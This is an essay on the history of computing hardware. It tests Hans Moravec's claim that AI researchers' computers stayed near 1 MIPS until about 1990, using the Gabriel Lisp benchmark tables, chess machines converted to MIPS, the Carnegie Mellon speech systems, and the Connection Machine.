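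None of these differences is large enough to hide the change. The SPARCstation 1 was about six times as fast as a Sun-3/75 and cost about the same or less, though its $8,995 price was probably for the smallest configuration. Users would not have seen the full gain in every task. Ousterhout found that operating systems were not speeding up as quickly as the hardware, so tasks such as handling files improved less than pure calculation.

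Personal computers had also passed 1 MIPS. McCallum lists a 1987 Dell at 2.15 MIPS for $4,499 and a 1990 Dell at 8.7 MIPS for $7,899. The 1990 Dell cost about $910 per MIPS, and the SPARCstation 1 about $900. Moravec was therefore right that computing power cost around $1,000 per MIPS in 1990, but a buyer with $8,000 or $9,000 got nine or ten MIPS. His statement that 1 MIPS cost $1,000 in a low-end personal computer does not show that AI researchers were working on such a computer.

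### When the plateau ended

Moravec's 1998 article describes this period in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In a passage on programs that read printed text, he wrote that "widely available computers reached 10 MIPS" at the end of the 1980s, which the benchmark tables confirm. But in his history of AI, he wrote that the era of 1 MIPS computers lasted until 1990, and that the computing power available to AI programs began to rise only afterwards.

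Both descriptions can be true if AI laboratories were slow to replace their machines, and Moravec's later figures imply that they were. He wrote that the power available to AI programs doubled yearly from 1990, to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Halving these figures for each year back to 1990 gives 1.9 and 2.0 MIPS. His typical researcher of 1990 therefore had a computer about as fast as a Sun-3, not a 1 MIPS machine, and would have reached 10 MIPS in 1992, roughly three years after machines of that speed became widely available.

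He gives no equipment lists to support that delay, so its length has to be estimated. Suppose that laboratories began buying 10 MIPS workstations in the middle of 1989 and replaced an equal number of old machines each year. The median researcher would get a new machine when half the replacements were complete:

| Time to replace all machines | When the median researcher reached 10 MIPS |
|---|---|
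| 2 years | mid-1990 |
| 3 years | end of 1990 |
| 4 years | mid-1991 |
| 5 years | end of 1991 |

A three- or four-year replacement cycle for workstations seems reasonable, which would mean that laboratories left the plateau in late 1990 or 1991. Groups that bought Sun-4s in 1987 or 1988 would have left it two or three years earlier. Laboratories had sometimes kept computers much longer, and the KA-10 was still the standard AI computer about ten years after DEC introduced it. But replacing a KA-10 had meant raising hundreds of thousands of dollars at once, while a laboratory could replace workstations one at a time for about $9,000 each.

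Moravec's date of 1990 is therefore about right for the speed of the typical machine, and possibly a year early. His account is most accurate for the decade before that. The KL-10, the VAX-11/780 and the Sun-3/75 were all between 1 and 1.8 relative MIPS, so a laboratory that had a KL-10 in 1978 and Sun-3s in 1988 had machines of nearly the same speed in both years. The computing power available to each person began to rise earlier, when researchers moved from shared VAXes to their own workstations, probably between 1985 and 1988 for many of them.

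## The same Lisp programs timed on different machines

Timing the same programs on every machine is a more direct test of speed than comparing MIPS ratings. Researchers at Stanford did this for Lisp in the early 1980s, and their results support a plateau in processor speed from the late 1970s to about 1985. The KL-10, which dated from 1975, still needed less processor time for most of the programs than a VAX, a Sun-2 or a standard Symbolics 3600. But a VAX could run three times as fast with one Lisp system as with another, so a machine's MIPS rating was a poor guide to how fast it ran Lisp.

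### How the study worked

The project began in February 1981 under John McCarthy and Richard Gabriel, a computer scientist at Stanford. In *LISP Timing Evaluation Project* (1981), they wrote that they wanted to give people a rational basis for choosing among Lisp systems. Gabriel published the full results in *Performance and Evaluation of Lisp Systems* (1985), with times for about a dozen Lisp systems on computers ranging from a small VAX to a Cray supercomputer. The people who had built or used each system supplied many of the times.

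The programs were mostly short. Five of them give a fair idea of the range:

- TAK does almost nothing except call itself. TAK(x, y, z) is z if y is at least as large as x. Otherwise it is TAK(TAK(x − 1, y, z), TAK(y − 1, z, x), TAK(z − 1, x, y)). Starting from 18, 12 and 6, it makes 63,609 calls and returns 7. It exists because McCarthy misremembered a function by Ikuo Takeuchi.
- Boyer is a small theorem prover. It uses 106 stored rules to rewrite a logical statement as nested "if" expressions, then checks that the statement is true in every case. Robert Boyer and J Moore wrote it to estimate how fast their full theorem prover would run on other Lisp systems.
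- Browse imitates a simple expert system. It creates a database of 100 objects and compares a set of search patterns with every description stored in it.
- Traverse builds a network of 100 linked records and goes through the whole network 250 times.
- FFT performs a fast Fourier transform, a standard calculation in signal processing, and tests arithmetic on fractions.

The table gives processor time in seconds. Most times exclude garbage collection (reclaiming memory that a program no longer needs), but those for Interlisp on the VAX include it. A machine's relative speed is the KL-10's time divided by that machine's time. For example, the VAX running Portable Standard Lisp (PSL) scores 6.47 ÷ 21.3 = 0.30 on Boyer. The last column is the geometric mean of these ratios for the first four programs.

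| Machine | Lisp system | TAK | Boyer | Browse | Traverse | FFT | Average speed (KL-10 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's KL-10 | MacLisp | 0.48 | 6.47 | 13.6 | 24.0 | 4.0 | 1 |
| DEC-20, with the same processor | PSL | 0.48 | 12.0 | 23.8 | 43.9 | 35.4 | 0.64 |
| VAX-11/780 | PSL | 0.83 | 21.3 | 41.2 | 72.4 | 60.6 | 0.37 |
| VAX-11/780 | DEC's Common Lisp | 1.83 | 46.8 | 118.5 | 161.7 | 32.7 | 0.16 |
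| VAX-11/780 | Franz Lisp, normal setting | 2.10 | 40.2 | 135.7 | 156.2 | – | 0.15 |
| VAX-11/780 | Interlisp | 3.08 | 53.3 | 111.5 | 255.8 | 22.8 | 0.12 |
| Symbolics 3600 | Common Lisp | 0.60 | 12.0 | 30.8 | 50.0 | 4.8 | 0.55 |
| Symbolics 3600 with faster instruction fetching | Common Lisp | 0.43 | 9.4 | 21.4 | 35.3 | 3.9 | 0.76 |
| Xerox Dorado | Interlisp | 0.52 | 17.1 | 52.5 | 63.9 | 1.6 | 0.43 |
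| Xerox Dolphin | Interlisp | 3.84 | 101.1 | 249.0 | 299.0 | 13.2 | 0.08 |
| Sun-2 | PSL | 1.44 | 31.3 | 61.9 | 125.0 | 139.1 | 0.23 |

The ranking changes a lot from program to program. The Dorado was nearly as fast as the KL-10 on TAK, about a quarter as fast on Browse, and 2.5 times as fast on FFT. The Dolphin took almost five times as long as a VAX with PSL to run Boyer, but it was more than four times as fast on FFT. An average over the first four programs is reasonable for AI work that mostly manipulated lists and symbols, but misleading for vision research that needed a lot of arithmetic.

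### Comparing the hardware

The fairest way to compare processors is to use the same Lisp system on each. PSL, which the University of Utah designed to run on many kinds of computer, makes this possible for three of the machines. On all four list-processing programs, the DEC-20 was 1.65 to 1.78 times as fast as the VAX, and the Sun-2 was 0.58 to 0.68 times as fast. If the VAX is counted as 1 MIPS, the DEC-20's KL-10 processor comes to about 1.7 MIPS and the Sun-2 to about 0.6. Both are close to the earlier estimates of 1.8 from DEC and 0.65 from the Sun's clock rate.

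The Symbolics 3600 is harder to compare because it did not run PSL. It was about 1.5 times as fast as a VAX running PSL, or twice as fast with better instruction fetching. Against a VAX running Common Lisp, those figures were 3.5 and 4.8. The comparison with PSL is the better measure of the hardware because PSL made better use of the VAX, though buyers who wanted Common Lisp on either machine would have seen the larger gain.

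By these measurements, an AI laboratory that replaced a KL-10 in the early 1980s generally got slower processors. This fits Moravec's plateau and even suggests a decline. But much faster computers could run Lisp by then. With PSL, an IBM 3081 mainframe was about 8.6 times as fast as the VAX on the four programs, and a Cray was 11.5 times as fast on Boyer. The Cray's advantage would probably have been larger if anyone had adapted PSL to it, because four of the five instructions in each function call only let compiled programs call uncompiled ones.

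### How much the Lisp system mattered

The VAX's average speed varied threefold among the four Lisp systems in the table, more than the hardware difference between a KL-10 and a Sun-2. The gap was much wider on TAK, where the slowest version took 27.6 seconds on a VAX-11/780, 33 times as long as PSL. That version used Franz Lisp with general-purpose arithmetic and a debugging option that looked up each function every time the program called it. Programmers often accepted some loss of speed in return for this kind of flexibility.

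Lisp systems on the KL-10 processor also differed widely in speed. A program called Triang, which searches for every solution to a peg-jumping puzzle, took 86 seconds in MacLisp and 2,326 in Interlisp, a factor of 27. Gabriel wrote TAK directly in machine instructions for Stanford's KL-10, and this version took 0.255 seconds, including time spent waiting for memory. MacLisp took 0.68 seconds on the same measure, so even a good Lisp compiler left more than half of the processor's speed unused on this program.

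Many Lisp developers improved their systems after seeing the results. The Dolphin's time for TAK fell from 11.2 seconds in November 1981 to 5.7 seconds two months later. Over the four years of the study, some systems became two or three times as fast overall. That is a gain of 19 to 32 per cent a year, similar to Nordhaus's 23 per cent for hardware. Moravec's chart leaves out these gains because better software does not change a machine's MIPS rating. Ordinary programs may have gained less, since the developers were working partly in response to these tests.

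### Garbage collection and other users

The KL-10 was faster than the 3600 on some programs only when garbage collection time was excluded. On Boyer it spent 11.6 seconds collecting garbage, nearly twice as long as on the proof itself, for a total of 18.1 seconds. The standard 3600 took 14.9 seconds, including virtual memory management. On Browse the totals were 53 seconds for the KL-10 and 34 for the 3600. The 3600 had 6 megabytes of memory and a carefully tuned garbage collector, so these were close to its best possible times. The KL-10 had about 15 megabytes, but a MacLisp program could address only 1.2 of them and probably had to collect garbage more often.

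None of these times include delays from other users. Gabriel measured those delays separately on the KL-10, and found that elapsed time rose in a straight line up to a load average of 10:

elapsed time = C × [1 + K × (L − 1)]

Here C is the time the program takes alone, L is the load average (when above 1), and K is a constant. He gives no value for K, but SUMEX found that each job got about 1/L of its processor, which makes K about 1. It is then possible to estimate how busy the KL-10 had to be before a single-user machine would finish Boyer sooner:

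| Single-user machine | Boyer, including garbage collection (seconds) | KL-10 load at which the times are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolics 3600 | 14.9 | faster even with no other users |
| Xerox Dorado | 30.3 | 1.7 |
| Sun-2 | 46.3 | 2.6 |
| Xerox Dolphin | 132.4 | 7.3 |

At SUMEX's usual afternoon load of 4 or 5, the Boyer benchmark would have taken 72 to 90 seconds on a KL-10. A Sun-2 would have finished it sooner, even though its processor was about a third as fast. A Dolphin would usually have been slower than the shared KL-10.

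### What small programs miss

Gabriel called benchmarking "a black art at best" and warned against using one result to rank whole systems. Masinter and Gabriel wrote in *Lisp Evaluation and Timing* (1982) that raw benchmarks were nearly useless to anyone who did not understand what each one tested.

Memory was the main difficulty with these timings. Small programs fit in a computer's cache, so they run faster than a large AI program would. When Gabriel ran TAK on Stanford's KL-10 with the cache switched off, the elapsed time rose from 0.75 seconds to 6.95 seconds. The processor time the system reported stayed at 0.6 seconds because it left out the time spent waiting for memory. The KL-10's times in the main table therefore seem too short. Correcting TAK for this would raise the other machines' relative speeds by about a quarter, and the correction could be greater for large programs.

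These tests included little measurement of programs too big for main memory. Peter Friedland, one of Gabriel's correspondents, was startled to find that a third more memory had increased a machine's speed by 300 per cent. Replacing a Sun-2 with a KL-10 processor would have given a laboratory a smaller gain. The times are therefore good evidence about processors, but not about how well a machine coped with a large knowledge base or a detailed picture.

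### The same programs in 1987

Other companies kept using Gabriel's programs. GigaMos Systems' *Gabriel Benchmarks*, a confidential table that a Lisp machine company compiled in December 1987, includes times for newer computers:

| Machine | TAK | Boyer | Browse | Traverse | Average speed (KL-10 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun-2, from Gabriel | 1.44 | 31.3 | 61.9 | 125.0 | 0.23 |
| Sun-3/260 | 0.24 | 6.6 | 22.1 | 25.2 | 1.0 |
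| Texas Instruments Explorer II | 0.25 | 6.0 | 12.6 | 35.0 | 1.1 |
| Sun-4/260 | 0.08 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 3.3 |

A fast Sun-3 matched the KL-10, and the Sun-4 was more than three times as fast. The Sun-4 was also 14 times as fast as the Sun-2. If the Sun-2 ran at 0.62 MIPS, the Sun-4 ran at about 8.7 MIPS, in line with its usual rating of 8 or 9. Better Lisp systems may account for some of the gain. The Lisp timings clearly show the end of the plateau, as do the Dhrystone and SPEC results.

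The programs stayed in use into the 1990s. According to the online guide *Description of Benchmarks*, a Sun Ultra 1 workstation from the mid-1990s ran TAK about 65 times as fast as a Symbolics 3600. SPEC also used a version of Gabriel's programs to test a Lisp interpreter in its 1995 suite. Moravec converted SPEC scores to get his figures for the late 1990s, so those figures may depend in small part on the same programs.

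### Two larger AI programs

Acuff's 1989 tests for KSL, Stanford's Knowledge Systems Laboratory, used two programs that KSL researchers worked with every day. SOAR, a general problem solver, solved a sliding-tile puzzle. BB1 added items to a shared store of information called a blackboard, then looked them up and deleted them. Each program had roughly 10,000 lines of Lisp. The times are for the whole run as a user would experience it, including garbage collection.

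| Machine | Lisp system | BB1 (seconds) | SOAR (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVAX II | VaxLisp | 207 | 1,851 |
| Sun-3/75 | Franz | 211 | 484 |
| Sun-3/75 | Kyoto | 96 | 697 |
| Sun-3/75 | Lucid | 90 | 278 |
| Symbolics 3645 | Symbolics | 111 | 193 |
| Sun-4/280 | Lucid | 34 | 82 |
| Explorer II Plus | Texas Instruments | 17 | 62 |

The choice of Lisp system affected running times too. On the Sun-3/75, Kyoto's Lisp ran BB1 more than twice as fast as Franz's did, but ran SOAR more slowly. The MicroVAX II had half the Sun-3/75's MIPS rating but took nearly seven times as long to run SOAR as the Sun did with Lucid's Lisp.

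With Lucid's Lisp on both machines, the Sun-4 ran BB1 2.6 times as fast as the Sun-3/75 and SOAR 3.4 times as fast, although its MIPS rating was four to five times as high. Displaying text could reduce the gain further. In one SOAR test, the Sun-4 was only 2.3 times as fast when the program printed its full output, but 4.5 times as fast when it printed much less. AI researchers who bought faster workstations in the late 1980s could therefore run their programs faster, but the gain was often smaller than the difference in MIPS ratings.

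A KSL brochure from about 1989 lists only one Sun-4 among the laboratory's computers, which served as the shared central computer. For Lisp work, the laboratory had 34 Explorers, two Symbolics machines and three Sun-3/75s. Its most common computer was the Apple Macintosh II. It used 80 of these for routine tasks, and 15 of the 80 had Lisp processor boards. A Macintosh II without one took 254 seconds to run BB1, more than seven times as long as the Sun-4.

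## AI projects with faster machines, 1971 to 1993

A few AI projects had far more computing power than the typical researcher. In 1977 Northwestern University's chess program ran on a computer of about 18 MIPS, ten times as fast as a KL-10. Speech researchers at Carnegie Mellon had a 3 MIPS multiprocessor in the late 1970s, and by 1992 they had a workstation with 100 MIPS of extra signal-processing hardware. The best available machine therefore did not stay near 1 MIPS. But much of this hardware could do only one kind of work, and a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors gave Moravec only twice the speed of the workstation on his desk.

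### Chess on borrowed supercomputers

Two engineering students at Northwestern began writing a chess program in their spare time in 1968. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)*, it won eight of the first ten North American computer championships. It always ran on large computers from Control Data Corporation (CDC), and a CDC hardware consultant joined the team. The programmers wrote the later versions entirely in assembly language, which gave them complete control over the instructions the machine executed.

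The program ran on machines well above 1 MIPS even before 1977. The Chessprogramming wiki's *CDC Cyber* lists it on a CDC 6600 in 1974, a Cyber 175 in 1975, and a Cyber 176 from 1976 to 1979. By McCallum's ratings, the 6600 was about 27 times as fast as the KA-10 that most AI laboratories were using.

Running on the Cyber 176, the program won the second world computer championship in Toronto in August 1977, against 15 other programs from eight countries. Sports Illustrated's *Let's go, big beige machine!* (1977) reported that the best programs could analyse as many as a million variations for each move. Moravec mentioned the program in his 1978 essay and called the Cyber about 20 times as fast as earlier chess computers. That ratio fits if the earlier computer was a PDP-10, but not if it was the 6600, which was already several times faster than a PDP-10.

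The chess program Cray Blitz, written by Robert Hyatt and Albert Gower at the University of Southern Mississippi, won the world computer chess championships of 1983 and 1986. It ran on Cray supercomputers, which no AI laboratory could easily have bought. ChessBase's *How much faster are computers today?* gives the price of the earlier Cray-1 as $8 million, plus $1 million for disks.

The team did not pay for its computer. According to a history of the program from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), the US weapons laboratory where the third team member worked, Cray Research provided time on a machine in Minnesota in 1983, and the players in New York reached it by telephone. The organisers held the games in the evenings and on Sundays, when computers were available, and spent $45,000 on telephone calls for all the teams. In his reply to Hanson, Moravec wrote that the CDC and Cray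 machines used for chess were "just being tested" before the manufacturers shipped them to weapons laboratories.

Borrowing computer time on evenings and Sundays once a year was enough to play a tournament, but not to support an AI project that needed to run experiments every day. Developing Cray Blitz also required more regular access. Harry Nelson, the team's third member, could run the program on Livermore's own machines, and he rewrote its slowest routines to suit the Cray.

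### Turning chess positions into MIPS

To put chess machines on the same scale as ordinary computers, Moravec multiplied the number of positions they examined per second by his average of 16,000 instructions per position. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions per second. The conversion is:

- 200,000,000 positions × 16,000 instructions = 3.2 trillion instructions per second
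- 3,200,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 3.2 million MIPS

The table applies the same conversion to earlier programs. Many of the speeds are approximate because Hyatt supplied them from memory in Don's *Nodes per second*, a 2011 online discussion.

| Program or machine | Year | Positions per second | Equivalent MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blitz, Hyatt's earlier program | 1976 | 100 | 1.6 |
| Northwestern's program on a Cyber 176 | 1976 to 1979 | 2,600 to 4,000 | 42 to 64 |
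| Belle | 1980 | 160,000 | 2,600 |
| Cray Blitz | 1983 | 10,000 to 20,000 | 160 to 320 |
| Cray Blitz, four processors | 1986 | 100,000 to 160,000 | 1,600 to 2,600 |
| Hitech | 1986 | 120,000 | 1,900 |
| ChipTest | 1987 | 400,000 to 500,000 | 6,400 to 8,000 |
| Deep Thought, two processors | 1988 | 750,000 | 12,000 |
| Deep Thought, six processors | 1989 | over 2 million | over 32,000 |
| Deep Blue | 1997 | 200 million | 3.2 million |

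Three machines in the discussion had a known or easily estimated speed, so they can be used to check Moravec's average of 16,000 instructions per position. Blitz ran on a 1.3 MIPS computer, so it used 13,000 instructions per position, which is close to that average. One participant, citing a 1980 book by the grandmaster Ludek Pachman, put the Cyber 176 at 18 MIPS and almost 4,000 positions per second. That is about 4,500 instructions per position, or 6,900 at Hyatt's lower figure of 2,600 positions per second. Moravec's conversion therefore overstates the Cyber's speed by a factor of two to four.

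The error is much larger for a commercial chess computer of about 1988, the Fidelity Excel. Another participant remembered it examining about 2,000 positions per second with a 12-megahertz Motorola 68000. Moravec's conversion would give it 32 MIPS, but scaling from the first Macintosh, which had the same processor at a lower clock rate, gives about 0.8 MIPS. That is about 400 instructions per position.

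Programs use different numbers of instructions per position because a simple one only counts the pieces, while an elaborate one also evaluates the pawns, the king's safety and much else. At 400 instructions per position, Deep Blue would be worth 80,000 MIPS instead of 3.2 million. That is certainly too low, since Deep Blue evaluated positions in far more detail than a cheap chess computer could, but it shows how much a knight's placement on Moravec's chart depends on the number of instructions assumed per position. *AI's Sudden Boil* describes the knights as the minimum general-purpose power that could imitate each machine, whereas 16,000 instructions per position is an average for existing programs, which will normally be higher than the minimum.

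Examining more positions did not always let a program search deeper, either. In Sceviour's *How fast was the Cray?*, another online discussion, Hyatt recalled that Cray Blitz and Belle both looked about eight half-moves ahead in 1983 (a half-move is one player's turn). Belle had to examine eight times as many positions to reach that depth, because its hardware could not use some of the methods that let Cray Blitz skip unpromising moves.

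### Machines that could only play chess

Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built Belle at Bell Laboratories. Its circuits were arranged like a chessboard, with a set for each square and wires running along the paths that pieces can take. A signal sent through the wires found every legal move in a position at once, while an ordinary computer would have had to check the squares one by one. According to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*, Belle cost $17,000 and beat Cray Blitz, which ran on a $10 million supercomputer, at the 1982 North American championship. LLNL describes the result as a draw, which Belle won on a tiebreak.

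At 2,600 equivalent MIPS, Belle cost less than $7 per MIPS, when a VAX-11/780 cost over $180,000. Nobody could have bought general computing power at close to that price. Belle's circuits executed instructions only for chess, so they could not have run a speech program or a theorem prover at any speed. Moravec put Deep Blue's general-purpose speed at about 1,000 MIPS, roughly one three-thousandth of its rating at chess. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) reports that a single Deep Blue chess chip examined 2 to 2.5 million positions per second, which is equivalent to 32,000 to 40,000 MIPS by Moravec's conversion.

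Chess hardware also became cheap enough for students to build. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) describes how four graduate students at Carnegie Mellon built ChipTest from parts left over from other projects, worth at most $1,000. Feng-hsiung Hsu had designed a chip that generated chess moves, and a US defence research agency paid to manufacture it under a programme for universities. The next machine, Deep Thought, started with about $5,000 from Hsu's adviser. It was a single circuit board with 250 chips, attached to a workstation.

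In November 1988 Deep Thought, the fastest chess machine of that year, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament. Students at Moravec's own university built it with no official sponsor, which does not fit well with Moravec's explanation that chess had fast machines because its prestige attracted large companies. His explanation does fit the Cyber and Cray programs, and later Deep Blue.

Hsu and colleagues also give figures that show how much speed helped. Looking one half-move further ahead multiplied the number of positions by about six and added about 200 points to a program's chess rating. Northwestern's program passed 2,000 points in 1979, when it examined up to 4,000 positions per second. For Deep Thought, the expected gain is:

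- 750,000 ÷ 4,000 = about 188 times as many positions
- log(188) ÷ log(6) = about 2.9 extra half-moves
- 2.9 × 200 = about 580 rating points

Deep Thought's rating in 1990 was 2,552, a gain of about 550. The close match is partly luck, because the students had also improved the search by making it follow forced sequences of moves further. Even so, the calculation supports Moravec's wider argument. Chess machines became hundreds of times faster during the supposed plateau, and programs went from good amateur play to beating grandmasters, mostly because of that speed.

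### A speech programme that assumed 100 MIPS

Speech researchers planned for fast computers from the start. In 1971 a group of scientists recommended a five-year programme to the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the US defence agency that funded much AI research. They wanted a system that could understand connected speech from many people, with a 1,000-word vocabulary, while misinterpreting fewer than 10 per cent of sentences. It was meant to respond in "a few times real-time" on a 100 MIPS machine. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Reddy put this requirement at about 300 million instructions for each second of speech.

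No AI laboratory had a 100 MIPS computer in 1971. Such a machine would have been about 260 times as fast as a KA-10. At that rate, a KA-10 would have needed 13 minutes to process one second of speech. The planners were evidently willing to set goals for hardware that did not yet exist or that only a few institutions could afford.

Raj Reddy led the work at Carnegie Mellon, which produced a series of systems. The table also gives the time each would have needed on a KL-10 with no other users. The error rates are only roughly comparable, because the systems performed different tasks and a system can get a word wrong but still find the right meaning.

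| System | Demonstrated | Million instructions per second of speech | Errors | KL-10 time per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA's goal | by 1976 | 300 | under 10% of meanings | 2 minutes 47 seconds |
| Hearsay-I | 1972 | 3 to 15 | 69% of sentences | 2 to 8 seconds |
| Dragon | 1974 | 14 to 50 | 51% of sentences | 8 to 28 seconds |
| Harpy | 1976 | 28 | 5% of meanings | 16 seconds |
| Hearsay-II | 1976 | 56 to 560 | 16% of meanings, with simple grammar | 31 seconds to 5 minutes |

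Harpy met ARPA's goals with less than a tenth of the expected computation. Its designers, Bruce Lowerre and Reddy, used a program to combine the grammar, vocabulary and possible pronunciations into one large network in advance. Every path through the network was a sentence the system could recognise. Harpy compared the recorded sounds with the network from left to right. At each step it kept the best path so far and any that scored nearly as well, and dropped the rest. With this method, called beam search, it never had to go back and restart from an earlier point.

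The network for the 1,011-word task had about 15,000 points and took 13 hours to prepare on a KL-10. That is around 84 billion instructions, or about 23 hours on a 1 MIPS workstation. Anyone who changed the grammar had to prepare the network again.

Harpy gives some support to McCarthy's view that AI needed ideas more than speed. Dragon had used about as many instructions as Harpy but got half its sentences wrong. Better methods made up for the missing 100 MIPS machine, at least in a restricted task. Reddy blamed the slow progress in speech recognition mainly on the number of possible designs, which he estimated at between a million and a hundred million, and which researchers could compare only by building complete systems.

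That search for a good design also required computer time. A test on 100 sentences, each lasting 2.6 seconds, would have taken over an hour on an otherwise idle KL-10, more than five hours on a KA-10, and over two days with a tenth of a KA-10. Harpy needed a 28 MIPS computer to answer as quickly as people spoke.

### Multiprocessors for speech and vision

Carnegie Mellon tried to get more speed by connecting many small computers. In 1971 its computer science department started building C.mmp, which had up to 16 PDP-11 minicomputers sharing one memory. A large switch connected each processor to every part of the memory, so 16 of them could read or write at the same time if each used a different part. *C.mmp* (1972), the original paper on the design, lists the department's research on speech and vision among the needs the machine had to meet.

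Mashburn's *The C.mmp/Hydra Project* rates C.mmp at 4.3 MIPS with a full set of the faster processors. The department had only eleven of those, which together gave 3.0 MIPS, or about 0.27 each. The shared memory held 2.7 megabytes. The department also used C.mmp for general time-sharing, so speech research did not always have the whole machine.

Peter Oleinick adapted Harpy to C.mmp for his doctoral thesis. Splitting the work among processors was difficult because all of them had to finish each step before any could begin the next, so the slowest held up the others. Processors also delayed one another when they needed the same part of the memory. *The Implementation and Evaluation of Parallel Algorithms on C.mmp* (Oleinick, 1978) reports that, after three rounds of improvements, eight processes ran Harpy 30 per cent faster than a single KL-10. This roughly matches the ratings, since eight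 processors at 0.27 MIPS total 2.2 MIPS and the KL-10 ran at 1.8.

Reddy reported that Harpy ran faster than real time on C.mmp for several tasks. Those tasks must have been much easier than the 1,011-word task, which needed nine times the computing power of all eleven processors.

C.mmp was therefore less than twice as fast as a KL-10. It used electronics from 1971 and 1972, but the department did not complete it until 1977, two years after the KL-10 came out. This fits Moravec's complaint, in his reply to Hanson, that robotics programmes had wasted a lot of effort on cheap special-purpose supercomputers for vision and similar work. He said each took about five years to become usable, and by then ordinary computers offered the same power for less money.

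Designers at Carnegie Mellon also worked on Harp, a processor for the innermost loops of speech and vision programs. It was meant to speed up the simple operations that took most of the time. They finished the design in 1975 but built only enough of a prototype to check that Harp would reach the planned speed.

In the 1980s Bolt, Beranek and Newman built the Butterfly, a multiprocessor with shared memory, and ran its own speech recognition system on it. The program ran 77 times as fast on 97 processors as on one. If each processor was as fast as the first Macintosh, at 0.5 MIPS, the program had the equivalent of almost 40 MIPS. An ordinary Sun-3 workstation of the time had 1.8 MIPS.

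Carnegie Mellon's Warp was a line of ten processors that passed data from one to the next. It could perform up to 100 million floating-point operations per second, and researchers installed one in the university's self-driving van, the Navlab. Warp was well suited to applying the same calculation to every point of a camera picture, which is much of the work in following a road. Its peak speed cannot be converted directly into MIPS, because few programs kept all ten processors busy and the machine handled programs with many branching decisions poorly. But it gave the Navlab far more computing power for vision than a Sun-3 could.

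By 1992 Reddy's group had a speech system, Sphinx II, with a vocabulary of several thousand words. Moravec lists its hardware as a 15 MIPS workstation with 100 MIPS of specialised signal-processing circuits. Speech researchers then had the computing power that ARPA's advisers had assumed in 1971, although most of it was not general-purpose.

### The Connection Machine

The Connection Machine had thousands of simple processors instead of a few fast ones. Daniel Hillis designed it at MIT's AI laboratory, partly to search large networks of facts, and the company Thinking Machines sold it from the mid-1980s. Each processor handled one bit at a time and had its own small memory. All the processors carried out the same instruction simultaneously, each on its own data, and exchanged results through a network.

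A one-bit processor needs at least 32 steps to add two 32-bit numbers, so the 65,536 processors in a full-size machine did the work of at most 2,048 ordinary 32-bit adders. A full-size CM-2, the second model, peaked at around 2,500 MIPS on such additions. Several AI laboratories, including the one at SRI, received smaller CM-2s with 4,096 processors, one sixteenth of the full number, which peaked at about 160 MIPS.

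Moravec tried to use one of these in 1992, during a sabbatical at Thinking Machines. His program built a map of a robot's surroundings from its sensor readings. The map was a grid of cells, and each reading added evidence about which cells along a line from the robot were empty or occupied. In outline, the machine had to do the following for every reading:

1. Calculate the evidence on a grid of its own.
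2. Line up that grid with the map, according to where the robot was and which way its sensor pointed.
3. Move each piece of evidence to the processor that held the matching cell of the map.
4. Add the evidence to the map.

Thousands of processors could do the calculation and the addition at the same time, but the two grids matched up differently for each reading, so the evidence had to move between processors repeatedly over a slow network. Moravec programmed the task in about half a dozen ways but never got more than about 40 MIPS of useful speed, an average of fewer than 10,000 instructions per second for each processor. If the machine ran at its peak whenever it was not communicating, it spent three quarters of its time moving data.

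The workstation on Moravec's desk was a Sun SPARCstation 2, which he rated at 20 MIPS. He concluded that two workstations would have been far better, cheaper and more convenient than the CM-2, which was expensive, was available only at certain times, and needed programs written specially for it.

His comparison would have favored the CM-2 much more a few years earlier. Thinking Machines introduced the CM-2 in 1987, when many researchers had a Sun-3. At 40 MIPS, it would have been about 22 times as fast as a Sun-3/75 and more than four times as fast as the first Sun-4. By 1992, improvements in workstations had removed most of that advantage. A laboratory that received a CM-2 early and had a program ready for it would have had one of the fastest machines in AI, even with the communication delay.

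Some work suited the machine much better than Moravec's map did. He considered it very good for cellular automata and finite element calculations, in which each point of a grid depends mainly on its immediate neighbours. Data travels only one step at a time, and the grid never has to be matched with another. Neural networks were a promising use in AI. In 1987 Guy Blelloch and Charles Rosenberg ran NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English text, on a Connection Machine at nearly twice the speed of a Cray-2 supercomputer. They too found that communication limited them more than processor speed did.

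Moravec wrote that other users shared his experience, and that the CM-2s in AI laboratories "got very little use". He gave no records of use and named only SRI, so this is one experienced user's impression. NETtalk shows that at least some AI researchers used the machines productively, but the most successful work may have been done by people close to the manufacturer, with larger machines and expert help. Moravec could therefore still be right about the 4,096-processor CM-2s that laboratories received.

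Experts outside AI also took this kind of design seriously. Bell (1992), in *Ultracomputers*, recalled predicting in 1989 that either of two designs could reach a trillion arithmetic operations per second by 1995. One had thousands of processors following the same instructions, as in the CM-2, and the other connected more than a thousand independent computers. Thinking Machines moved to the second design with its next model, the CM-5, which linked ordinary Sparc processors through a more flexible network. Moravec thought the CM-5 would have been more useful for AI, but the smallest one cost a few million dollars, and he knew of no AI project that could afford it.

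Researchers could instead connect the workstations they already had. Moravec ran learning programs on a few dozen at a time, for weeks over the holidays, and said many others had done the same. Thirty workstations at 10 MIPS each would have provided 300 MIPS, several times what he got from the CM-2. Connecting workstations worked for programs that could be divided into independent parts and left to run. It was impractical for controlling a robot every day, because colleagues complained when their computers slowed down.

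### How quickly the best machines improved

The table compares these machines with computers common in AI at about the same time. It leaves out chess hardware. The ratios are rough because the speeds come from different kinds of rating.

| Year | Project | Machine | MIPS | Common AI machine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Northwestern's chess program | CDC 6600 | 5.4 | KA-10, 0.2 | 27 |
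| 1977 | Northwestern's chess program | Cyber 176 | 18 | KA-10, 0.38 | 47 |
| 1978 | Harpy | C.mmp | 3.0 | KL-10, 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Late 1980s | Speech recognition | Butterfly | about 40 | Sun-3, 1.8 | about 20 |
| 1992 | Moravec's map | CM-2 | 40 | SPARCstation 2, 20 | 2 |
| 1992 | Sphinx II | Workstation with signal-processing circuits | 115 | Workstation, 15 | 8 |

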